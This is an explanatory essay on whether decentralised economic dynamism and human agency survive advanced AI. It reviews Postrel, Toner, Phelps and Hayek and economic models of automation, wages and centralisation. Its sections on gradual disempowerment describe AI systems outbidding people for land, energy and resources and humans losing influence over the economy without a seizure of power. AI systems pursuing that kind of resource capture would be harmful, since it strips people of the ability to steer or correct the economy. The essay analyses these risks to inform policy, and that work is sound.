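# Human disempowerment in an AI economy and whether decentralised economic dynamism survives advanced AI

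## What economic dynamism means and why human agency is part of the question

Economic dynamism is continuing creation, discovery and competition by many independent actors, with no one directing the whole. In a dynamic economy, a cook can open a restaurant because she thinks her town wants one, without anyone having to approve the plan first. No one knows beforehand which plans will work. She may find that too few customers come, and a rival can copy the dishes that sell.

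Writers on the subject have mostly assumed that the cook, the customers and the rival are people. Artificial intelligence (AI) puts that assumption in doubt. AI systems already write software and carry out parts of research projects, and companies are giving them longer tasks and more decisions. If AI comes to do most of the work, an economy might keep producing new things quickly while its people play little part in it. It is unclear whether that economy would still be dynamic, or whether its people would still have a say in its direction.

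### Postrel's dynamism and stasis

This sense of "dynamism" comes from Virginia Postrel, an American journalist who edited the magazine *Reason* in the 1990s. In *The Future & Its Enemies*, Postrel (1998) argued that the old division between left and right explained less and less about American politics. Pat Buchanan on the right and Ralph Nader on the left both opposed free trade. Both preferred stasis, Postrel's name for an economy or policy that puts stability and central control first. Some stasists want to return to an older way of life and others want experts to plan a new one, but both want a society that changes "only with permission from some central authority". Dynamists, by contrast, accept that they don't know where society is going.

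In a talk at the Independent Institute, Postrel used contact lenses as one example of why there is no final destination to plan for, since each improvement led people to want another. Early lenses were ground glass, and nobody could wear them for more than two hours without serious damage. Hard plastic lenses solved that, and then people wanted lenses they could sleep in, then lenses cheap enough to throw away, then lenses that made their eyes look like a cat's.

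Dynamists still want rules. Reason's *The Bonds of Life*, which Postrel adapted from the book, lists five characteristics of the rules that let this kind of trial and error go on:

1. They allow individuals, and groups of individuals, to act on their own knowledge. When the British hairdresser Vidal Sassoon moved to New York in 1966, the state wanted him to pass a test in finger waving and reverse pincurling, which he thought had gone out with silent films. Sassoon and his customers knew things about hair that the regulators didn't, and the test had no room for them.
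2. They apply to simple, generic units and allow them to combine in many different ways. A shipping container can hold chainsaws or Barbie dolls, and it goes from train to truck to ship without anyone unpacking it. Contract law is generic in the same way: it deals with a party A and a party B, whoever they are.
3. They permit credible, understandable, enduring and enforceable commitments. The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto imagined owning a button-making machine in Lima while a friend had the sales contacts. They could split the proceeds 60–40, but with no way to enforce the deal over the long term the friend goes into business with a relative instead, who makes worse buttons.
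4. They protect criticism, competition and feedback. A paper towel called ScotTowels Junior did not fit on ordinary paper-towel racks. Shoppers have to be free to leave such a thing on the shelf, and its maker has to bear the loss.
5. They establish a framework within which people can create nested, competing frameworks of more specific rules. Princeton requires a senior thesis and Northeastern requires work internships. Either rule would be oppressive as a national law, but a student who dislikes one university can choose the other.

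The fifth characteristic allows for many rigid, top-down organisations. McDonald's, for example, can require the same menu everywhere, as long as people can eat somewhere else.

### Growth is a separate matter

The five rules do not include output, and a country can get richer with very little dynamism. A state electricity company that builds the same approved power station every year could raise output on schedule without anyone starting, changing or stopping anything. The economist Lynne Kiesling writes in Knowledge Problem's *Progress and Its Enemies* that a stasist can be perfectly happy with growth, provided that it comes from a known and predictable process. Conversely, a street where restaurants open and close all year is full of experiments, but may end the year serving no more meals than at the start.

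The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter called the constant replacement of old products and firms by new ones "creative destruction", though he expected the individual entrepreneur to eventually become unnecessary to it. In *Mass Flourishing and Economic Dynamism*, the Nobel laureate Edmund Phelps (2024) defines dynamism as the desire and capability of a nation's people to innovate, and says that most innovation came from ordinary people in all sorts of businesses.

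Phelps also has some evidence that an economy can grow fast without much dynamism. His co-author Raicho Bojilov estimated rates of home-grown innovation for the decades after the Second World War, and got 1.02 for the United States and 0.76 for Britain, against 0.42 for Germany, 0.40 for Italy and 0.32 for France. Yet Germany, Italy and France all boomed in those years. Phelps (2013, *Mass Flourishing*) explained in a Stockholm lecture that countries that had fallen far behind could raise productivity faster than their own dynamism would allow, for as long as there were foreign innovations left to copy. Bojilov's estimates should be treated with caution, since productivity data don't separate invented ideas from borrowed ones. But growth through copying is a familiar mechanism, and it suggests one way to picture a rich AI economy. Everyone might end up where these estimates put postwar France,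 growing mostly on ideas from elsewhere, but the ideas would come from data centres and the catching up would never finish.

Phelps would count that as a loss even if incomes kept rising. He thinks prosperity includes both material gains and what he calls flourishing, the successful exercise of one's creativity and talents. As evidence for the second part, he cites surveys in which reported job satisfaction tends to be higher in nations whose people say they want initiative and challenge at work. This gives his view some support, but a correlation between attitudes is far from showing that people need to innovate in order to live well.

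### Does it count if people are not taking part?

Postrel wrote in 1998 and had no particular reason to say whether her independent actors had to be human. In her May 2025 essay *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, claims that human agency is a core component of dynamism and that anyone applying the idea to AI has to say so explicitly. She also criticises some AI safety proposals as stasist.

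Toner thinks Postrel would not celebrate a world in which wealthy corporations create, discover and compete while most people can't participate. By the same reasoning, she argues, if AI makes the decisions and people are dead or powerless, the result is not real dynamism, "even if there were a vibrant AI economy of invention and creation". In a footnote, Toner considers dropping the condition and says this leads to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "a Disneyland with no children", which she describes as much easier to achieve and much less appealing.

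Toner admits that Postrel doesn't write directly about this human requirement, and Postrel's texts support both readings. A passage of the book quoted by Cafe Hayek (2021) clearly supports Toner. It credits dynamism with making use of "the human quest to create and discover", through experiments "in which we all engage when left free to do so". But the first of several examples of dynamic systems in the Reason essay is "digital organisms" that evolve better computer programs, and no human has to take part in each round of that evolution. The second rule is also a difficulty for Toner, because if the law should treat the parties to a contract as a generic A and B, nothing in the rule itself prevents both from being software. So the human requirement looks more like an amendment to the five rules than a consequence of them, although Postrel would probably accept it.

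Another reason for wanting the amendment is that the rules can give people permission to do business but can't guarantee that they will be able to compete. Sassoon could already cut hair and De Soto's imagined partner could already sell buttons, but bad or missing law was in the way. De Soto's researchers found that opening a small garment factory legally in Peru took 289 days and 11 permits, a problem a reformer would know how to fix. But even if the permit took an afternoon and every rule on Postrel's list were intact, the factory could still fail because no human-run factory could match an automated one's prices.

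The social psychologist Felicia Pratto (2020) treats power as a combination of a party's own capacity and what the environment allows, and empowerment as being able to achieve one's goals. Dynamist rules act on the environment. For most of history that focus was reasonable, because there was little doubt that people had the capacity to do something useful for each other.

Economic dynamism can be understood in a thin or a thick sense. In the thin sense, an economy is dynamic if new products and firms keep appearing and old ones keep disappearing, whoever or whatever is responsible. In the thick sense, people must also take part: they start some of the firms, make some of the risky investments, and can stop things they don't like. Whether dynamism survives advanced AI depends greatly on which sense is meant. Competing AI-run companies could plausibly satisfy the thin sense without any people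 involved, so the survival of thin dynamism would be little evidence that the thick kind had survived.

Even if the medicines work and dinner is cheap, it may matter who thought of them, so the thin sense of dynamism may not be enough. One reason is the flourishing Phelps describes. Another is that the medicines and dinners may be good for people only because people are still involved as workers and buyers, and this could stop. Explaining this second reason requires some more definitions.

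### Human agency and two ways of losing it

Human agency is people's ability to set their own aims, act on them and change the outcome. The ability to change the outcome is the easiest to lose without noticing, because people can keep making and carrying out plans long after their actions have stopped having much effect.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone seizing power. It calls people disempowered when they are unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". It distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs or take part in economic decisions.

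A bookkeeper today can refuse a job, ask for more money, or leave and take some clients with her, and her employer has to consider all three possibilities. Under relative disempowerment, she lives comfortably on dividends or a government payment, but no firm needs her labour, so her refusal to work doesn't affect any employer. Under absolute disempowerment, that income no longer covers rent and heating. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this could happen even in a wealthy economy if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, raising the price of necessities while total output grows.

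Consumers have influence because shops want their money. If a supermarket's bread gets worse, they can buy it elsewhere, and if enough of them do, the supermarket will fix it. Consumers could become richer and still have very little effect on what the economy produces, if household spending became small compared with what AI-run businesses buy from each other. In the absolute case, suppliers have stopped selling some of the goods consumers need because other customers are more profitable.

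The business owner is a slightly odd case because she may seem to have lost nothing. She owns a café and keeps the profits. But software chooses the suppliers, sets the prices and decides whom to hire, and she has learned that if she overrules it, she loses money to the café across the road, which follows its own software's decisions. If most businesses run this way, owners as a group are relatively disempowered even if their profits are excellent. She would be absolutely disempowered if she couldn't get premises or credit at all, or if markets moved too fast and were too opaque for her to make any informed decisions.

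Views differ on how bad a relative loss of power is. Pratto treats power as absolute, with survival as the basic goal, so the bookkeeper living on her dividends hasn't obviously lost any just because machines have gained a lot. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity would have lost an enormous amount of potential even if living standards held up, because it could no longer direct resources towards ends of its choosing. The disagreement seems to depend on whether people value steering the economy for its own sake or only as a means to comfort and safety. If it is only a means, a good enough guarantee of comfort would replace it, and the remaining question is whether anyone could enforce that guarantee.

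Relative disempowerment also complicates the thick sense of dynamism. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever but remain marginal within the states around them. A human economy could become marginal in a similar way. People might open more bakeries and theatre companies than they do now, and these would be genuine experiments, some of which would fail, but people would be doing this without influencing the direction of the wider economy. That would be thick dynamism on a small scale, and it would satisfy the first two parts of agency far better than the third.

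### What AI agents can do at the end of 2026

How soon any of this matters depends on AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out long tasks without instruction at each step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, rates tasks by how long they take a person, and it updated its measurements in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The trend is clearest where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). *The Most Important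 Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues that workplace data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. OpenAI's researchers say that the key ideas behind its recent models still came mostly from people, and that they remain better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, though one said he was not at all sure this would last.

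## Whether growth can continue without human labour

Several economists have modelled what would happen if AI no longer needed human help in research or any other job. In most of their models, output can keep growing without human labour. Wages do less well than output, and in some models automation damages the economy that adopts it. The results depend heavily on assumptions about who owns the machines, who saves and who buys the output.

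### Restrepo's two ways of doing a job

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from a list of every kind of work the economy uses. People can do each kind, and so can computers, given enough compute (the computing resources on which AI systems run). For any one kind of work he writes:

X = L + Q/α

In the equation X = L + Q/α, X is the amount of work done, L is human labour, Q is the compute spent on the job, and α is the compute needed to do what one person does. If α for hotel cleaning is 50, then three cleaners and 100 units of compute do as much as five cleaners. For work that no computer can do, α is infinite and Q/α is zero.

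Restrepo then makes two assumptions. The first is that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). He includes physical work, because computers can control machines, and even therapy, where he thinks enough compute could make up for a missing human touch. The second is that total compute grows without limit. AGI in this sense means only that computers could do every kind of work. Using them for a job still takes compute that could have done something else, so some jobs may stay with people.

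He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if, for output to grow indefinitely, either the amount of that work or the value of a little more of it must also grow indefinitely. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics, science and decision-making. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else expands, without the price of that work rising excessively. He suggests crafts, hospitality, literature, customer support and judicial work as examples, and says academic economics may be another. These are only illustrations, because which work is a bottleneck depends on what people will want in future.

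His main result is that computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, compute would keep expanding the supply of the others while the supply of this one stayed fixed. Its price would rise until it exceeded the cost of doing the work with compute, and somebody would then switch to compute.

Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage, the principle that two trading partners both gain when each specialises in what it is relatively better at. When a very large country trades with a very small one, the large country ends up making both goods, because the small one can't supply enough of either. People, like the small country, would still have something useful to do, but AI would also do every essential job.

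### From multiplying to adding

In a hypothetical clinic, each patient needs an hour of diagnosis, which computers can do, and an hour of treatment, which only nurses can do. With 100 nurse-hours, the clinic can see at most 100 patients, however much compute it buys. Once it has enough compute to diagnose all of them, more compute doesn't help, but another nurse-hour lets it see one more patient.

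Now suppose machines can treat patients too, and that one unit of compute does an hour of either job. With 1,000 units of compute and the same 100 nurse-hours, the clinic has 1,100 hours of work to divide equally between diagnosis and treatment, so it sees 550 patients. With 10,000 units, it sees 5,050. In both cases, another hour of nursing adds half a patient.

Restrepo's proof does this for the whole economy. When computers can do all bottleneck work, an hour of labour is equivalent to the compute that would replace it, so labour and compute form a single pool. He assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. If all work is a bottleneck, output is then:

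Y = A(Q + H)

Q is now the economy's entire compute, H is the compute that all human labour saves, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. Supplementary work adds a separate term for the people who do it, and this term can't exceed the value of the compute that would replace them. The number of people and their skills limit H, but nothing limits Q, so in the long run output grows at the same rate as compute.

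### Positive wages and a vanishing labour share

In this economy, a worker is worth the compute that her employer saves by hiring her. Suppose that replacing a year of a bookkeeper's work takes 40,000 units of compute, and that each unit could produce a dollar's worth of output elsewhere. If she asks for more than $40,000, her employer will use compute instead. If she accepts much less, another employer can profit by hiring her and putting the compute to another use, so competition brings her pay back to about $40,000. People in supplementary jobs that computers haven't taken over earn less than the value of the compute needed to replace them, so nobody automates those jobs.

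Wages therefore stay positive but stop rising with output. The labour share, the fraction of national income paid for human work, falls towards zero because the rest of national income keeps growing. As a simplified example, if all human work is equivalent to one unit of compute, and each unit of compute produces one unit of output, then an economy with human workers and Q units of compute produces 1 + Q. Total wages are 1, so the labour share is 1/(1 + Q).

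| Compute (Q) | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 99 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 1 | 0.1% |

No worker's pay falls in the table, and the rest of the income goes to whoever owns the compute. But if all workers went on strike, output would halve when Q is 1 and fall by only 0.1% when Q is 1,000. This is a very pure form of relative disempowerment, and it explains Restrepo's title.

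Restrepo's figures suggest that the labour share could take some time to fall. He cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that the economy's computers have a peak capacity of about 10²¹, a 2023 figure. Eight billion brains would have at least 8,000 times that capacity. If AGI arrived with only that much hardware, and replacing a person took as much computation as a brain performs, the labour share would start above 99.9%. If compute then doubled every year, the share would take 13 to 23 years to fall to half.

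A brain's computing power may be a poor measure of the compute needed to do its owner's job, so estimates based on it are very rough. Accounting software, for example, doesn't have to simulate an accountant's brain. If jobs take far less computation than the brain performs, the labour share falls sooner and wages settle at a lower level.

### Objections to Restrepo's model

Restrepo also claims that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. He imagines moving some of them to a zone without AI, where they could produce what they did before. If they produced more there than they earn outside, setting up the zone would raise the economy's output. He assumes that competitive markets already arrange production in the best possible way, so workers must earn at least as much outside as they could produce in the zone. Some workers could still lose, because the argument only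 covers total wages. Restrepo accepts that it fails if workers in the zone have to compete with AI companies for other scarce resources, though he expects AGI to increase the supply of things like land and energy.

In *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less sure that workers gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but workers today are somewhere in between. Some of them, like the clinic's nurses, may earn a premium because machines do the rest of the job cheaply and only people can finish it. Restrepo's model includes this premium, which workers lose when a machine can do their last remaining task. If compute is scarce, the adjustment is gradual, because firms have to accumulate enough of it before automation pays. If compute is plentiful and firms are only waiting for a method that works, wages can drop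 suddenly. Restrepo also assumes that workers are paid what their labour is worth, but Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to prevent this.

They also doubt that compute can replace everyone, such as athletes, whom people watch partly because a human being is struggling. But they point out that output can keep growing without AI doing all work, as long as it can do a sufficient set of tasks.

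Constant returns to scale is a more doubtful assumption. A shortage of rare minerals could limit growth even if AI is very capable. People also change what they buy as they get richer, and some goods, such as the best house on the street, can't be provided to everyone however much compute there is. Some people may want creative or challenging work for its own sake, as Phelps believes, and full automation would then take away something they value.

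Thompson and colleagues' last objection is that Restrepo simply assumes that compute keeps growing. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although graphics chips and other parallel processors kept improving for longer. Better algorithms can substitute for hardware, and between 2014 and 2023 they had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models. But algorithms have theoretical limits too, and if both kinds of progress stopped, doubling computing power would double its cost. Automation can also be possible long before it is worth paying for. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of computer vision which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

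This argument mostly implies that the same outcome would arrive later. If compute stopped growing altogether, though, the outcome would change. In the simplified example, if compute stopped at Q = 1, the labour share would stay at 50% permanently.

### Wages can collapse before full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024) find in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that wages can collapse while there are still jobs that only people can do. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the others. At first, automation helps workers because machines take over the simple tasks and people concentrate on the rest, where their work becomes more valuable because the other tasks depend on it.

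Automation lowers wages when it leaves too many people competing for too few human tasks. Suppose that machines provide ten units of working capacity for every unit of labour, or about 91% of the total. Once machines can do more than that share of tasks, the tasks that only humans can do can't usefully occupy everyone. Some people then do tasks that machines can also do, for what a machine would earn. Employers have no reason to pay more than that to people in the remaining human jobs, so all wages fall. In an example with these proportions and strongly complementary tasks, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85%.

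Building more machines postpones the point at which labour stops being scarce, because a larger share of tasks must be automated first. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, never all of them | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
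| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18% a year. The parameters imply that the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5. But workers in this model would also earn 0.5 if there were no automation. The wage collapse is therefore compatible with Restrepo's claim that workers gain, because Restrepo compares the end of the process with a world before compute, while Korinek and Suh compare it with something like the present.

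The model has a single household that owns all the capital and does all the work. When wages collapse, the same household receives the profits, so nobody is left without an income. By the paper's formula, this household must save 56% of output in the long run for the economy to grow at 18%. Real workers with no capital and falling wages could not save that much.

Korinek and Suh also consider a fixed resource such as minerals. When it accounts for 10% of production, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, labour stops being scarce after 25, and growth eventually gives way to stagnation. This is a serious limit on growth, but it applies equally with or without human labour. They also find that wages could keep growing, even when machines could do everything, if society reserved enough of what they call nostalgic jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for people.

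### When savers lose their wages

Someone has to save the output that becomes new machines. In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015) use an overlapping-generations model, in which young and old people coexist and have different sources of income. *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times*, an article on the macroeconomics of robotics, explains how this difference affects saving. Young people, who mostly own their labour, save, while older people, who hold most of the financial wealth, spend their savings. If robots raise profits and cut wages, income moves from savers to spenders, and national saving tends to fall.

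Less saving leaves the next generation with less capital, which can lower its wages and leave it with less to save. In the later version, *Robots Are Us* (2019), smart machines can make everyone worse off in the long run through this process, though only "under the right conditions". Carefully designed redistribution can prevent this, but blunt measures, such as restricting the labour supply, can make it worse.

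The result depends heavily on who saves. The decline need not happen if the old invested their gains instead of spending them, or if a government taxed those gains and invested the money for the young. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) uses a related model and finds that more productive robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low. In some versions, small improvements in robots made people worse off but large ones eventually made them better off, and redistribution between generations could ensure that everyone gained. A well-run pension fund might therefore prevent the harm these models describe.

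### When customers lose their wages

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) examines how layoffs reduce spending. Suppose ten identical firms each pay workers $100 for a job that AI can do for $30. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost wages elsewhere, and workers spend half their income on what the ten firms sell. Each layoff then saves the employer $70 and costs the ten firms $35 in sales. But the employer bears only a tenth of that loss, or $3.50, and the other nine firms bear the rest.

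Each firm therefore has too little reason to limit its automation. If each further task is harder to automate than the one before, the ten firms automate 1.9 times as much as would maximise their combined profits. With very many firms, the ratio rises to 2.

In a harsher case, laid-off workers recover nothing and workers spend everything they earn on the firms' products. Each layoff now costs the ten firms a combined $100 in sales and saves the firm that made it $70. If there are no difficulties in installing the AI, every firm still replaces all its workers, and every firm ends up $30 worse off per job than if none had. Foreseeing this doesn't change what the firms do, because a firm that kept its workers would still lose sales from its rivals' layoffs and would miss out on the savings.

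More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales from its layoffs, so it would stop automating at the most profitable level, whereas each firm in a crowded market bears only a small share of the loss it causes. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants a dynamic economy, because dynamism partly means having many independent competitors. A universal basic income would not change the firms' behaviour in this model, since it adds the same amount to sales however many people they lay off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task. In the milder example the tax would be $31.50, the loss that automating the task imposes on the other nine firms.

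The model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. In the milder example, the problem would disappear if they spent at least half, but in the harsher one, no amount of spending by owners would be enough. The problem also depends on laid-off workers recovering less income than they lost. If they moved to better-paid jobs, layoffs would increase sales, and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses, which is fair, though new occupations have often made up for this in the long run.

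Even on the model's own assumptions, automation doesn't stop production. In the basic version, firms produce the same quantity of goods at every level of automation, although the paper's introduction warns of "boundless productivity and zero demand". Falling spending lowers prices and hurts profits and wages, but it doesn't reduce output. Spending from outside the group keeps demand above zero even when no workers remain. The authors acknowledge that when the model lets AI raise output, their monetary measure of welfare understates what people can buy.

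There is little evidence so far that firms are in this trap. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. But ordinary cost-cutting could also explain the layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that the distinctive sign of the trap would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and that displacement hasn't yet reached the necessary scale.

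### What the models take as given

In Restrepo's model, compute can also do science. Better technology then makes all compute more productive, so output grows faster than compute does. If compute grows by 20% a year and new ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate (a value of 2 for the relevant parameter), output grows by 30% a year. Growth doesn't accelerate without limit, because Restrepo fixes the growth of compute in advance. Korinek and Suh get a different result largely because the economy in their model reinvests its output in more capital for research. Once machines do enough of the work in both research and production, growth accelerates without limit.

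In both cases, research turns work into better technology without anyone having to choose between rival ideas or spend ten years on one that turns out to be wrong. Korinek and Suh's threshold for what machines can do rises at a fixed rate, whatever anyone in the economy decides. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let new firms enter the market, but each entrant is a copy of the existing firms.

Restrepo counts decision-making as a likely bottleneck, so his main result implies that computers would eventually do that too. But his model assumes that decisions are already as good as they can be. He finds the competitive outcome by working out which use of labour and compute gives the most output, which is also what a planner with the same information would choose. The model therefore leaves out people like the cook in the first section, who had to open her restaurant to find out whether anyone would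 come. Growth without human labour looks possible in these models, subject to physical limits and to someone saving enough, but the equations would be the same whether a million firms competed for compute or a single owner allocated all of it.

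## Whether AI moves economic decisions from many people to a few centres

Models like Restrepo's take all the relevant information as given. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that this assumption leaves out the main economic problem. With complete information, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. But in a real economy, millions of people each have only a little of the information, and what they have is often contradictory.

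### Hayek on local knowledge and prices

Experts can, at least in principle, collect scientific knowledge in one place, but Hayek was more concerned with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who earns his living by filling empty space on tramp steamers. A central office with excellent engineers might still not know that a particular ship is leaving half empty on Tuesday, and the ship would sail before anyone reported it. Statistics don't help much, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters. Some local knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people use it but can't readily write it down or hand it over. A cyclist, for example, can balance without being able to explain how.

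Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make economic decisions. He also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, which he learns from prices. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price of tin rises. A cannery owner then uses less tin or switches to a substitute. Switching raises the substitute's price, so its other users buy less of it. Hardly any of these people know, or need to know, why tin became scarcer.

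The argument assumes that sending a price to the person with local knowledge is easier than sending all that knowledge to a central office. That was clearly true in 1945, but computers have steadily made it easier to move and use information since then.

### A headquarters and two managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, use a model of a firm to ask what happens when AI lowers these costs much further. Imagine a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Somebody must hold the decision rights over each café, meaning the authority to decide what to do with the premises and the ovens. In this kind of model those rights belong to the owner, because no contract can cover everything that might happen. Events occur in this order:

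1. The headquarters and the managers agree on who will own the cafés.
2. Each of them puts in effort that no contract can specify. A manager might learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat.
3. The cafés earn money, and the three parties divide it according to what each contributes.

The model measures each party's contribution by its Shapley value, which is the average amount the party adds when the parties arrive in a random order. Half the time, a manager arrives before the headquarters and adds only what she could earn alone, because the two managers can't do business together without the headquarters. She arrives second, just after the headquarters, one time in six, and last one time in three.

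This gives a manager a good reason to want her own café. If she owns it, learning local tastes also raises what she could earn without a deal with headquarters. If headquarters owns it, she would earn nothing without a deal, so she has less reason to learn those tastes.

Central ownership has the advantage of coordination. In the model, a multiplier, λ, measures how much more valuable extra effort becomes when the headquarters controls both cafés rather than one. A second number, α (unrelated to Restrepo's α), is the share of the value of a manager's effort that she could obtain without the headquarters.

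Suppose that an extra day spent learning local tastes is worth $60 when a manager and the headquarters run one café together, and that α is 0.5, so the day is worth $30 to her alone. If she owns the café, the day brings her a sixth of $60 plus half of $30, or $25. If the headquarters owns both cafés, it brings her a sixth of $60 multiplied by λ, or $10 × λ. She also gets a share of what all three produce together, but this is the same in both cases. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to make the effort if λ is above 2.5. The general condition is:

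λ > 1 + 3α

The headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. Central ownership can sometimes be better even without this condition.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's local knowledge. They assume that each café is useless without its manager's knowledge, which only she can have. A headquarters that owns both cafés but has the cooperation of only one manager can't do anything with the other café. The manager's calculation then no longer includes the multiplier. Her extra day brings her $10 if the headquarters owns the café and $25 if she does. The headquarters has the same incentives either way, so local ownership is now better, however large the potential gains from coordination.

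### When a shop can run without its manager's knowledge

AI changes this result if it can turn the manager's knowledge into something the headquarters can own. Suppose a manager orders the stock for one shop in a chain. She buys extra cold drinks before home football matches, and she always stocks peppermint ice cream because one large family buys it every week. A buyer at the headquarters would be unlikely to guess either of these things. But the chain's software records every order she places, along with sales, waste, the weather and the local calendar. After a few years, a model trained on these records can order about as well as she does in an ordinary week, even though she has never explained her reasons to anyone.

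The headquarters can now combine what the manager knew with similar knowledge about every other shop. It can move unsold drinks to a town with a heatwave, or bargain with one supplier for the whole chain. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, λ reappears, and central ownership is again better whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α. The manager's position is also weaker. Her knowledge would once have left with her if she quit, but now her replacement only has to follow the software's orders.

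Retailers were centralising decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its shops to its headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. These examples show that computers and communication networks can help move decisions from shops to headquarters, but they are easy cases because biscuits and groceries come in standard units and every sale leaves a record.

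The shop's records show what the manager did in situations she has already met. If the factory across the road is about to close, she may hear about it from customers weeks before it affects sales. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still do better in rare situations with little data, and that local decisions may be especially valuable in times of turbulence or innovation. They expect this advantage to shrink as AI improves. It might shrink more slowly than they expect if managers who no longer place orders also stop producing the kind of records the software was trained on.

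### How many shops a headquarters can handle

Even if all the local knowledge were in one place, somebody would have to process it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information per second. They extend their model to N similar shops and a headquarters that can coordinate only K of them. Central ownership is then certain to be better if:

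λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

For a chain of 100 shops, with α still at 0.5, the condition gives these thresholds:

| Shops the headquarters can coordinate | Central ownership is certain to be better if λ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15.1 |
| 50 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.5 |

If the headquarters can handle only ten of the 100 shops, coordination would have to make effort about 15 times as valuable. If AI lets the headquarters handle all 100, coordination would have to make effort only 1.5 times as valuable. AI can increase the number of shops the headquarters can handle because a model can take in hundreds of pages at once and look up relevant facts in very large datasets.

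Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that these two changes will lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. The direction is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown because they don't estimate λ or α for any real firm. They also assume that the multiplier is the same whether the headquarters coordinates two shops or a hundred. Their evidence of rising concentration mostly concerns older information technology, so it doesn't show how strong the effect of AI will be.

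### AI can also help the people on the spot

Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, agrees that AI could centralise decisions this way but thinks it could also decentralise them. In many franchises, the tacit knowledge of marketing and supply chains is at headquarters, while the local manager follows a written manual. If AI can copy a good shop manager's knowledge, it can presumably copy a good head office's too. A restaurant owner could then forecast demand and manage her stock as well as a large chain does, and might leave the franchise.

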